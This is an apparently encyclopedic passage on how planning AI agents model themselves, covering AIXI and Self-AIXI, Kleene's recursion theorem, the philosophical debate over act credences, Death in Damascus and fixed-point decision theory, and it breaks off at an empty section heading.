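# Recursive self-modelling and self-reference in planning AI agents

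## What it takes for a planner to model itself

A planner is an agent that chooses an action by predicting the results of each available action and comparing them. A chess program works this way, and so does a driver who picks a route by imagining the traffic on each road. The results depend partly on the rest of the world and partly on what the planner does next. So a planner that looks more than one step ahead needs some account of its own later behaviour, and that account has to cover the process that uses it. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains agents by reward), decision theory, logic and the philosophy of mind disagree about how complete such an account can be, and about whether a planner should have one at all.

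### A decision in two steps

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. A *world model* is the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe after each action. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Value depends on both the environment and the policy, so the same maze has a higher value for an agent that tends to take the correct turns.

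Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it collects 6 points and the task ends. If it goes right, it enters a room with two levers, one of which gives 10 points and the other nothing. The robot's world model contains all of this, with no uncertainty. The world model alone does not determine the value of going right, because it does not specify which lever the robot will pull.

The robot can assume that it will take the best action when it gets there. Going right is then worth the maximum of 10 and 0, which beats the 6 for going left. Alternatively, the robot can predict which lever it will pull, which requires a *self-model*, a representation of itself and above all of its own policy. If the self-model assigns probability *p* to the lever worth 10, going right is worth 10*p*, and the robot should go right only if *p* is above 0.6. A robot that pulls the wrong lever half the time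 does better going left, because going right is worth only 5.

In symbols, write $Q(h,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, $e$ for what the agent then observes, $r$ for the reward that comes with it, and $\rho(a' \mid hae)$ for the probability that the self-model gives to the next action $a'$. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the two rules are

$$Q_{\max}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,r+\max_{a'}Q_{\max}(hae,a')\,\big]$$

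$$Q_{\text{self}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,r+\textstyle\sum_{a'}\rho(a'\mid hae)\,Q_{\text{self}}(hae,a')\,\big]$$

They agree whenever the self-model predicts, rightly or wrongly, that the agent will always choose the best action. A planner can also combine them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent that takes the maximum over its next *k* actions and uses the self-model's predictions for everything after that. Even with *k* = 1, the agent takes the long term into account, because the self-model's predictions extend indefinitely into the future.

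A planner that assumes it can choose the best action at every later step can make a mistake that experience doesn't correct. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post, describes an agent that plays the same game repeatedly, where one action gives a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the round. The agent's learned model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent learns which state the rewarding action leads to and what happens when it does nothing, but it never learns that the rewarding action forces it to do nothing, because its own actions are inputs to the model, not something the model predicts. It therefore keeps planning as if it could choose freely at every later step. The proposed fix is a second model that predicts the next state without taking an action as input, and so has to learn the agent's own behaviour. The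 agent uses the first model for the action it is considering and the second for what comes after. A designer who knew about the restriction could instead write it into the world model as a limit on the available actions, so the example doesn't prove that every planner needs a self-model.

Capable agents do seem to need the usual kind of model, which describes the environment and takes the agent's actions as inputs. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of this kind from its policy alone. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the goals get longer. Agents that aim only at the next step need no such model. The proof covers finite environments with fixed rules.

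Predicting the agent is a different task from predicting its environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a model might predict: observations given actions, actions given observations, or the two together as they unfold. The models needed for these can differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, the environment hides a single bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. A long run of "leave it alone" keeps producing new degrees of confidence about the bit, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. If the environment is coupled to a simple controller that always resets after one or two such actions, a finite model can predict everything the combined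 system does. But a planner has to compare actions, which requires predictions for actions it will not take, and the finite model gives no prediction for a third "leave it alone" in a row.

### AIXI, and agents inside and outside their worlds

The best-known ideal of a planner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every program that could be turning its actions into observations and rewards, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler worlds count for more, and drops those that disagree with what it has seen. Then it plans. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step *k*, with *m* as the last step, as

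$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer, *q* is a candidate program for the world, and *o* and *r* are observations and rewards. The sums range over the world's possible responses, and the maxima over AIXI's possible actions. So AIXI, like the optimistic robot, assumes it will take the best action at every later step of its decision tree.

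No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, however long it runs, but AIXI's hypotheses are all programs. Its hypotheses therefore exclude AIXI itself and any world containing another AIXI. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), raises the question of whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm, "and this recursively". AIXI's formula has no separate part for self-modelling.

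AIXI is a *decoupled* agent, which means it treats its own policy as outside the world it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Their other character, Emmy, is an *embedded* agent, part of the world she is trying to predict and improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, the world may contain copies of her, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. When Alexei asks what happens if he presses a button, he is asking about a function whose input he can freely vary. Emmy's action is not a free input, so it is much less clear what the same question means for her.

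A self-model is not enough to make an agent embedded. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces every maximum after the first with a prediction of its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likens this to human planning, since people plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will follow. Yet Meulemans and colleagues class Self-AIXI as decoupled, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions inform only the former, and its observations only the latter. Their own embedded agents have a single set of beliefs, about "universes" that generate actions and observations together. Taking an action can change what such an agent expects of the rest of the world, beyond the action's causal effects, and decision theorists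 disagree about whether it should.

### Does a self-model have to contain itself?

An old objection holds that embedded agents of this sort cannot model their world exactly. The world contains the agent, so an exact model must contain the agent and therefore the agent's model, which must contain a model of itself, and so on without end. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI agents, gives a version based on size, in which a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent and so could not fit inside the agent's head.

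There are really two worries here. One is that a complete self-description would be endlessly long. The other is that, even with the description in hand, the agent could not work out what it implies. Only the worry about length has a clean answer, and the logician Stephen Kleene gave it in 1938, in two lines at the end of a section of a short paper. His second recursion theorem concerns any computable procedure *f* that takes a program text and some further input. For every such *f* there is a program *z* that applies *f* to *its own* text: running *z* on input *x* gives *f*(*z*, *x*). Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, passes on the logician Leo Harrington's summary: "You need a number z̃? You got it!" (The number is the code of the program.)

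The proof is short enough to give. Write {*e*}(*x*) for the output of program *e* on input *x*. There is a mechanical operation *S* that builds a piece of data into a program, so that {*S*(*e*, *y*)}(*x*) = {*e*}(*y*, *x*). Now let *e* be a program that takes two inputs, *t* and *x*, and computes *f*(*S*(*t*, *t*), *x*). Feed *e* its own text by setting *z* = *S*(*e*, *e*). Then

{*z*}(*x*) = {*e*}(*e*, *x*) = *f*(*S*(*e*, *e*), *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

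The simplest illustration is a program that prints its own source code, which programmers call a quine. This one, in the language Python, is 41 characters long:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The quoted string is a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The final instruction prints the template with the gap filled by a quoted copy of the template itself, which reproduces the whole line. The program avoids infinite nesting because it stores one template and a rule for rebuilding the rest. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine of the 1940s has the same design. A copier first duplicates the machine's blueprint without interpreting it, so the blueprint doesn't need to contain a picture of itself. A builder then follows one of the copies to make a new machine, which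 receives the other copy.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists, among other uses of the theorem, a program that recognises itself. A planner could also put its own code into its world model, which would roughly double its length. The theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but not that any particular agent is one. Zhang and colleagues make this point about language models. To model itself in this way, a network would need access to an adequate description of its own parameters, and they find no evidence that current models have complete access to such a description.

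The worry about working out the consequences is much harder to resolve. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) contrasts a program's text with its behaviour. It is easy to check whether the text includes a given character, but no general method can determine whether a program always returns zero. This is shown by a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it. If an agent instead runs its own code to see what happens, that code will reach the point of running itself, and the regress that Kleene removed from the description returns as running time. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that simulates itself, but they have to cap the simulation at a fixed number of steps. Without the cap, it might never finish, and Kleene's theorem would not apply in the form they use.

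Limited computing power makes self-modelling harder still. Suppose a planner considers every hypothesis up to *l* bits long and runs each for *t* steps. A commenter under *World-models containing self-models* worked out that the planner needs on the order of $2^l \times t$ steps in total, but a hypothesis about the planner has only *t* steps to predict that whole computation. Even with *l* = 20, which is far too short for a useful program, the hypothesis has to predict a computation about a million times longer than its own. It can only do this by shortcut or approximation. This seems the right way to think about the problem embedded agents face in general. According to MIRI, such an agent could have a correct description of its world, including itself, and still be able to infer the consequences "only very approximately".

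### Three meanings of "level"

People who write about self-reference often speak of its levels or orders, and they do not all mean the same thing.

In the theory of planning, a level is usually a simulation inside a simulation. A planner predicts a later version of itself that is predicting an even later one, or two agents each predict the other's predictions. More levels require more computation, and the question is whether the process ever has to stop or can settle on an answer that is right at every level.

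In logic, a level is a formal system, and one system is above another when it can prove that whatever the lower system proves is true. The higher system doesn't need to simulate the lower one, because a proof can cover everything a system will ever prove without running it. Löb's theorem, which concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs, prevents a consistent and reasonably strong system from proving that everything it proves is true. A stronger system can prove this about the first, but a still stronger one is then needed to prove the same about the second. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem this limit creates for an agent that wants to build or become a more powerful reasoner.

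Philosophers of mind call a mental state "higher-order" if it is about another mental state, as the awareness of being in pain is about the pain. On the view known as higher-order perception, this awareness comes from a kind of inner monitoring that resembles sight or hearing. People notice that they are annoyed without simulating their own brains or proving anything. A program that runs its own code for a thousand steps has a model of itself in something like Hutter's technical sense, but it is an open question whether it has any mental states to be aware of.

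## The view that an agent cannot predict the choice it is making

The self-model described so far forecasts what a planner will do later. In the rule for $Q_{\text{self}}(h,a)$, it gives a probability to the next action $a'$ but none to $a$, the action the planner is choosing now. An embedded agent's complete set of beliefs about the world would include a probability for that action too. The probability an agent gives to an action it is still deciding about is an *act credence*. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent has no act credences, or at least should not use them.

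### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The main defenders of this view are the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, and Levi's slogan for it is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, an agent never assigns probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among, and in the strong version it assigns them no probabilities at all. Both versions apply only to an agent predicting the choice it is currently making. Other people can predict that choice, the agent could have predicted it earlier, and Levi also holds that the agent can predict its later choices.

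In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that the weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is false, though for trivial reasons. Someone choosing between red and white wine can be certain of having one or the other, and so already assigns probability 1 to a prediction about the choice. Probability 0 also doesn't always mean that something is ruled out. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to do so. Levi's own weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning one consistent with everything it fully believes. His strong thesis is much the same as Rabinowicz's.

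The strong thesis covers more than the agent's own actions. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is then also a probability of his going to Iraq. More generally, if an event *E* is more likely given action *A* than without it, the probability calculus implies

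$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \neg A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \neg A)}$$

An agent with no probability for *A* therefore can't have one for *E* either, if it knows how likely *E* is with and without *A*. Spohn and Levi accept this. The agent can still compare actions by what follows from each, because that requires only the conditional probabilities, which it keeps.

### Betting on one's own choice

One argument for the strong thesis relies on the standard way of measuring a credence, which is to ask what the agent would pay for a bet. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a *betting rate* of 0.7 on rain, and on the standard view that rate is their credence.

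Now suppose the bet is on the agent's own choice. Action A is worth 10 to it and action B is worth 9, so without a bet it does A. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 5 if the agent does B. If the agent buys the ticket at price *P* and then does B, it ends up with 9 + 5 − *P*, which is more than 10 whenever *P* is below 4. So it will pay almost 4 for a prize of 5, a betting rate of nearly 0.8 on an action it would not otherwise have taken. This rate reflects the incentive the ticket creates rather than the agent's belief about what it will do. The rate also changes with the size of the prize. The agent will pay up to 1 for a prize of 2, a rate of 0.5, and up to 19 for a prize of 20, a rate of 0.95. Spohn's point was that only the net gain matters, which here has to exceed 1, and that the odds are irrelevant.

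By contrast, the agent loses nothing by paying 5 for a ticket that pays 5 if it does A, since it can then do A. Its betting rate on A is therefore 1. Levi argues from this that if betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do A, and by the weak thesis B is then no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the only options an agent ever has are the ones it would be rational to take, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out. Levi thinks these principles must sometimes rule something out, so he gives up act credences. He claims only that they can't also serve as betting rates, not that having them is incoherent.

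Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to take a package without being willing to take its parts. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate together, but will not accelerate if there is any doubt about swerving. Likewise, an agent that doubts whether it will do A may refuse to pay 5 for the ticket. Levi replies that an agent in control of its choice can choose the package, and that an agent without such control isn't deliberating. Levi seems to be right about that, and Rabinowicz himself eventually grants that current options have no betting rates.

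Rabinowicz rejects the step from betting rates to credences. Hájek makes the same point with a bet on falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the credence it was supposed to measure, which doesn't show that he had none. This answer looks sufficient unless one takes credences to be nothing but dispositions to bet. Frank Ramsey, who founded the subjective theory of probability in the 1920s, defined credences by choices among gambles. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that act credences have no place in his model. They compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches. The pattern of settings reveals what the agent believes about everything else, but no setting is left over to reveal a belief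 about the switches themselves.

Rabinowicz finds one kind of bet that could measure an agent's credence that it will do an act B. The agent agrees to trade a ticket that pays out if it does B, at a fixed price, without knowing whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Suppose the ticket pays 5 and costs 2, and the agent's credence in B is *q*. Buying is worth 5*q* − 2 and selling is worth 2 − 5*q*. An agent that judges the deal by the worse of these will accept only if *q* is exactly 0.4. Because the agent doesn't know which side it will be on, the deal gives it no motive to do B or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such ignorance is very rare.

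Levi's remaining worry is that principles of choice would have no use. Hájek replies that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing what it will choose, because it hasn't yet worked out which option is best. If an ideal reasoner could see the best option immediately, it would not need to deliberate, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. A planner that is still computing the values of its actions is in the situation Hájek describes.

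### The argument that act credences are useless

Spohn also has a simpler argument, which he thinks makes the strong thesis so intuitive. An agent chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may". For the robot at the fork, going left would be worth 6 points whether the robot was almost certain it would go left or almost certain it would not. Since act credences make no difference to the choice, Spohn sees no reason to include them in the theory.

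Even the philosopher James Joyce, a leading critic of the strong thesis, agrees with part of this. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". Rabinowicz replies that an agent has no reason to give up a credence just because it is useless. The agent may have had good evidence about its coming choice before it began to deliberate, and starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. An act credence might also save effort, since an agent has little reason to think hard about an option that looks unattractive and that it will probably not take. Spohn told Rabinowicz that this second point belongs to a theory of how deliberation proceeds, which Spohn considers entirely different from decision theory.

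Hájek adds that credences have other uses, above all recording uncertainty, and an agent that hasn't made up its mind is uncertain what it will do. Some parts of game theory also rely on act credences. In a *correlated equilibrium*, as theorists usually present it, each player acts on a signal, and everyone knows the probabilities of everyone's actions, including their own. Levi instead treats this reliance on act credences as a reason to doubt correlated equilibrium. The disagreement affects which results in game theory one can accept.

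### Deciding as a way of knowing

Hájek finds it especially odd that the strong thesis denies an agent credences about its own choice. The agent has all the evidence an onlooker has, plus inside knowledge of its own leanings, so it should be best placed to say how likely its action is. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, turn this objection into a defence. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis: "deliberation annihilates reflexive credences".) They borrow the philosopher Richard Moran's idea that questions about one's present state of mind are *transparent*. Someone asked whether they believe it is raining looks out of the window, not into their own mind. In the same way, someone asked "What will you do?" while deciding considers what to do. The agent does end up knowing more than the onlooker, but it gets that knowledge by deciding.

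Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house where the owner asks each morning whether the guest will have toast and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. If the second question is instead whether they expect to order it *today*, it only repeats the first. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a prediction, which rests on evidence of what is likely, and the view of your future that comes with a decision, which rests on your reasons for acting. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided on it.

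On the strong thesis, any credences an agent had about its choice vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends. Hájek objects that the agent learns nothing at either moment that could justify the change. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over, so it would be misleading to report her as 75% sure now. These examples show that the gaps are harmless, but not that a deliberating agent must have them, since an airport could add a second screen to show the time while the flaps turn.

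Liu and Price base the claim of necessity on who is responsible for the choice. A phone assistant could assign a perfectly good probability to your breakfast order while you were still deciding. But the assistant isn't responsible for the order, so on Moran's notion of agency the probability isn't yours. Liu and Price accept that the strong thesis is false of an extended agent made up of you and the phone. A planner whose world model covers its own behaviour resembles this extended agent, because one component outputs a probability for the current action and another selects the action. Whether to call that probability the planner's own credence is a question of terminology, separate from whether the selecting component should use it.

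Joyce's main reply to Levi is that beliefs about one's own decisions are *self-fulfilling*. If an agent is sure that believing "I will do A" would make it do A, it can adopt the belief without prior evidence, because holding the belief supplies the evidence. Such a belief differs from wishful thinking only because it makes itself true. On Joyce's account, the agent's confidence that it will decide on A rises and falls during deliberation with how good A looks, and the agent can legitimately ignore what its past behaviour suggests. Liu and Price argue that this is much closer to Levi's view than Joyce supposes. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a partial belief, while Ramsey and Levi distinguish intentions from beliefs. None of them thinks that a deliberating agent should predict its choice from its past behaviour.

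In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A would-be marathon runner has kept 30% of past exercise resolutions. Another has a perfect record but needs a place in the race, which a lottery awards with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat sticking to the training like a lottery draw, because it is up to them. Vavova thinks the 30% is still relevant, but that deliberation changes what such evidence is useful for. For example, a smoker who knows how often attempts to quit fail can get help in advance or wait for a less stressful time. The marathon case is less of a problem for Levi than it seems, because most of the training consists of later choices, which he doesn't object to predicting.

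### Death in Damascus

The uselessness argument is harder to defend in a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. An agent in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, is already waiting in whichever city he predicted the agent would be in. Suppose the agent values survival at 100 and the journey to Aleppo at −10, and is certain that Death predicted correctly. Its act credence for Aleppo, *p*, is then also its probability that Death is in Aleppo.

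*Causal decision theory* values an action by what it would bring about, and the agent's journey can't move Death, who has already taken up his position. So the agent uses its current probabilities for where Death is, and gets

$$U(\text{Aleppo})=100(1-p)-10=90-100p,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=100p$$

| Act credence for Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 20 |
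| 0.45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 70 |
| 1 | −10 | 100 |

An agent that expects to stay should flee, and one that expects to flee should stay. The two options have equal value only when 90 − 100*p* = 100*p*, at *p* = 0.45. Spohn's premise is therefore false for this agent, because the agent can't compare its options without an act credence. Joyce's warning still holds. The agent uses its act credence only as evidence about where Death is, and never reasons that it should go to Aleppo because it probably will.

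The result depends on how accurately Death predicts. If the agent thinks that Death is right at most 55% of the time, no gain in safety outweighs the disutility of the journey, so staying is at least as good at every act credence. The result also depends on valuing actions causally. An *evidential* decision theorist values each action on the supposition that the agent performs it. With a perfect predictor, that gives −10 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus, so the agent stays without needing *p*.

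If the agent can't have act credences, it may have no probability for Death's location either, and then it can't do the causal calculation. Hájek treats this as a reason to allow act credences, while Levi treats it as a reason to doubt causal decision theory. Levi says that Newcomb's problem, in which someone has also predicted the agent's choice, isn't a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction. He and his critics therefore disagree about which problems a rational agent can face, not just about terminology.

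### Letting the credence settle

If an agent does have act credences, it can revise them as it deliberates until they settle. Brian Skyrms developed a theory of this kind in 1990, which Hájek summarises. The agent begins undecided, with some credence in each option. It compares each option's expected value with the value of its present state of indecision, raises its credence in whatever does better, and then recalculates. When *p*, its credence in going to Aleppo, is 0.2, Aleppo is worth 70, Damascus 20, and the agent's mixture of the two 30, so the agent raises *p*. At *p* = 0.7, it lowers *p*. If the steps are small enough, *p* settles at 0.45, a *deliberational equilibrium* in which further deliberation doesn't change the credences. In ordinary problems, the process ends with a credence of almost 1 in a single action.

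Frank Arntzenius (2008) goes further and identifies a *mixed decision* with the credences the agent holds when rational deliberation ends. Joyce also models deliberation step by step, with partial intentions developing towards a full one. Liu and Price do not object to such models, because they allow credences that result from earlier, tentative deliberation. They object only to forecasting the choice from outside evidence while making it. Their version of the thesis is therefore compatible with a theory on which deliberation consists of changing act credences.

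The agent still can't use the equilibrium to choose a city, because at 0.45 both have an expected value of 45. If it leans towards Aleppo and notices, its credence that it will choose Aleppo rises and Damascus looks better again. And if Death predicts every choice correctly, the agent dies in either city, so neither choice achieves the expected value of 45.

An agent that assigns credences to everything, including its own acts, needs a way to tell which events are up to it. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, proposes that an agent regards itself as controlling a set of alternatives when their probabilities track how desirable it finds them. It would therefore regard itself as controlling which wine it orders but not whether it rains. He offers this as a middle course in the debate, since it lets the agent be part of the world it has beliefs about and still recognize what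 it can choose.

### Choosing a credence in order to act

In Damascus, an agent that always takes the option with the higher causal value will flee if *p* is below 0.45 and stay if *p* is above it, so any such credence is inaccurate. A credence of exactly 0.45 is accurate only if the agent breaks the tie by fleeing with probability 0.45. A prediction that stays correct once the agent has taken it into account is a *fixed point*. Abram Demski's essay *FixDT* describes a decision theory, which he credits above all to Scott Garrabrant, in which all an agent does is choose among fixed points.

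The agent's beliefs take the form of a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) gives the probabilities that events would have if the agent adopted the probabilities *p*. For events that don't depend on the agent's beliefs, *f* gives the same probability whatever *p* is. The agent must adopt a *p* with *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that adopting its beliefs doesn't make them wrong, and it picks the one with the highest expected value. Demski requires *f* to be continuous, which guarantees that at least one such *p* exists.

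A robot's motor could be wired to the robot's own probability that the motor will run, so that the motor turns on if the probability is high enough and stays off otherwise. "It will run" and "it will not run" are then each self-consistent predictions, and the robot makes the motor run by settling on the first. It doesn't need a separate list of actions, because an action is just something in the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. This is nearly the opposite of the strong thesis, since the agent acts by having an act credence. It also makes Joyce's idea of self-fulfilling belief the whole mechanism of choice.

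In the Damascus case, suppose that the agent goes to Aleppo with a probability *p* equal to its act credence, whatever that is. Every credence is then a fixed point, and under the theory the agent can pick the one with the best results. If Death always foresees the actual journey, the expected value is −10*p*, and the best choice is *p* = 0, which means staying. If Death knows only the odds and picks his own city independently at the same odds, the expected value is 190*p* − 200*p*². This reaches its maximum of 45.125 at *p* = 0.475, slightly above the value of 45 at the deliberational equilibrium. The difference arises because an agent following Skyrms's procedure takes Death's odds as given at each step, whereas this agent accounts for how they change with its own.

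All this assumes that the agent knows *f*. Demski doubts that the agent could learn *f*, though he stresses that he hasn't proved this. The agent sees only what happens under the probabilities it adopts. Suppose that the motor turns on when the robot's credence that it will run is above 0.5, and that running is the better outcome. Under a mistaken hypothesis, the motor's real chance of running is always half the robot's credence. If the robot gives this hypothesis enough weight, "it will not run" becomes the only fixed point. The motor then stays off, as the hypothesis predicts, so the robot never finds out that the hypothesis is wrong.

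Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. A point is *attractive* if credences near it produce outcomes closer to it, so that hypotheses pushing credences towards it keep turning out right. The reverse holds for a *repulsive* point. Which points are attractive depends on how the world reacts to the agent, and an attractive point need not be a good one. A designer could build the motor to favour better outcomes, but the motor would then have to encode which outcomes are better, and this moves part of the decision from the agent to one of its components.

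Demski's other illustration is a television network that forecasts bank runs, knowing that its forecasts help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts and the runs keep increasing. The executives could cut every forecast by 10% to reduce the number of runs. But viewers might learn to add the 10% back, and the forecasts would no longer match what the network expects.

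## The view that a planner should predict its own behaviour

The disagreement about act credences concerns the choice an agent is making now. Even Levi accepts that an agent can predict its later choices, and some reinforcement learning researchers think a planner should. One reason, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues give in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, is that a planner that searches through possible futures has to search again after every new observation, which wastes the computation from the previous step. An agent that learns a policy keeps the benefit of that computation. Another reason is that a planner can't work out some of its later behaviour by searching, however long it searches.

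### What a better computer would be worth

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an agent with limited memory and speed, which can only approximate the values of its actions. Better hardware would make the approximations more accurate, so the agent will often have reason to acquire some. But suppose it calculates values by recursion, working from each action to the possible observations, then to the best next action, and so on. To value the upgrade, it has to calculate what it would calculate with the upgrade, and its current hardware can't do that in the time the environment allows.

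Hibbard's *self-modelling agent* replaces the recursion with a prediction based on its past. At step *t* it goes back to each earlier step *i* and calculates how well things went from there:

$$\mathrm{ov}_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $u(h_j)$ is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the history up to step *j*, and the discount factor γ makes later utilities count for less. The denominator corrects for the record stopping at *t*. With γ = 0.5 and a utility of 1 at each of three steps, the sum is 1.75 and the denominator is 0.875. The result is 2, which equals the infinite sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ….

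The agent adds these values to its record as if they were further observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favouring short programs. That program predicts both the world and the agent's own values. The agent uses it to predict the value that will follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. It doesn't look further ahead, so it makes no assumption about what kind of agent it will be later.

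This lets the agent value an upgrade without simulating the upgraded version of itself. If its results improved whenever it had more memory, the program can capture the pattern and extend it. Hibbard compares this to chess, where a program's rating depends fairly regularly on its search depth, so one can predict how well a deeper-searching program will play before building it. A correspondent in *self modeling and motivated value selection* similarly suggests that a model far too small to simulate the real world might still predict how an agent's score would change if it bought more hardware. The agent can also learn from other agents. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) argues that a short program will tend to explain the agent's own improvements and those of other agents in the same way.

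The self-model may seem circular, since it predicts values that depend on actions that depend on the self-model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only an approximate model of the world and of itself. *World-models containing self-models* takes a similar view, that a computable agent can learn about itself along with everything else without great difficulty. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses well. The recorded values reflect the agent's past behaviour, and Hibbard's definition doesn't make it try an upgrade whose effects it has never observed.

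Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a guarantee for an agent with a similar design, which they call AIQI. For each action, AIQI directly predicts its own total reward over the next *H* steps, without a separate model of the world. It learns the true total only when those steps are over, so it records totals at intervals of at least *H* steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but acts at random with a small probability. With suitable settings, its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. The proof requires that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of rewards under its own behaviour. AIQI's lack of a separate world model doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a policy can itself contain enough information to recover a world model.

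The guarantee also depends on AIQI learning from its own actions. If it learns from another agent's record, it values each action by how well that agent did afterwards. For example, a chess program that studied a player who opened well and then blundered would learn to avoid those openings, even if it could have won from them.

### Self-AIXI

Unlike AIQI, Self-AIXI has a world model. It starts with a list of possible environments ν and a list of possible policies π, any of which might be the one it is following. Catt and colleagues combine each list into a mixture, a weighted average of what its members predict:

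$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid ha),\qquad \zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here *e* stands for an observation together with its reward. The weights follow Bayes' rule. When Self-AIXI observes something, the environments that made it likely gain weight. When it acts, the policies that made the action likely gain weight. The mixture ζ is therefore a self-model that the agent learns by watching what it does. It gives each action the value

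$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

The term $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the environment is ν and the agent takes action *a* now, then follows policy π. The inner sum averages this over environments, weighting each by its probability given history *h*. The outer sum averages the result over policies, weighting each by the probability that the agent is following it. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

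The formula contains no maximum over later actions, so any foresight has to come from the self-model. The agent chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as acting the way ζ predicts. The chosen action then becomes part of the history, and ζ learns from it. Eventually ζ can predict that the agent will keep making such improvements, which changes the values and leads to better choices. Catt and colleagues add that a separate self-model is easier to inspect than an agent whose parts are mixed together, although this advantage disappears if the self-model is itself a black box.

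### How a short search becomes a long one

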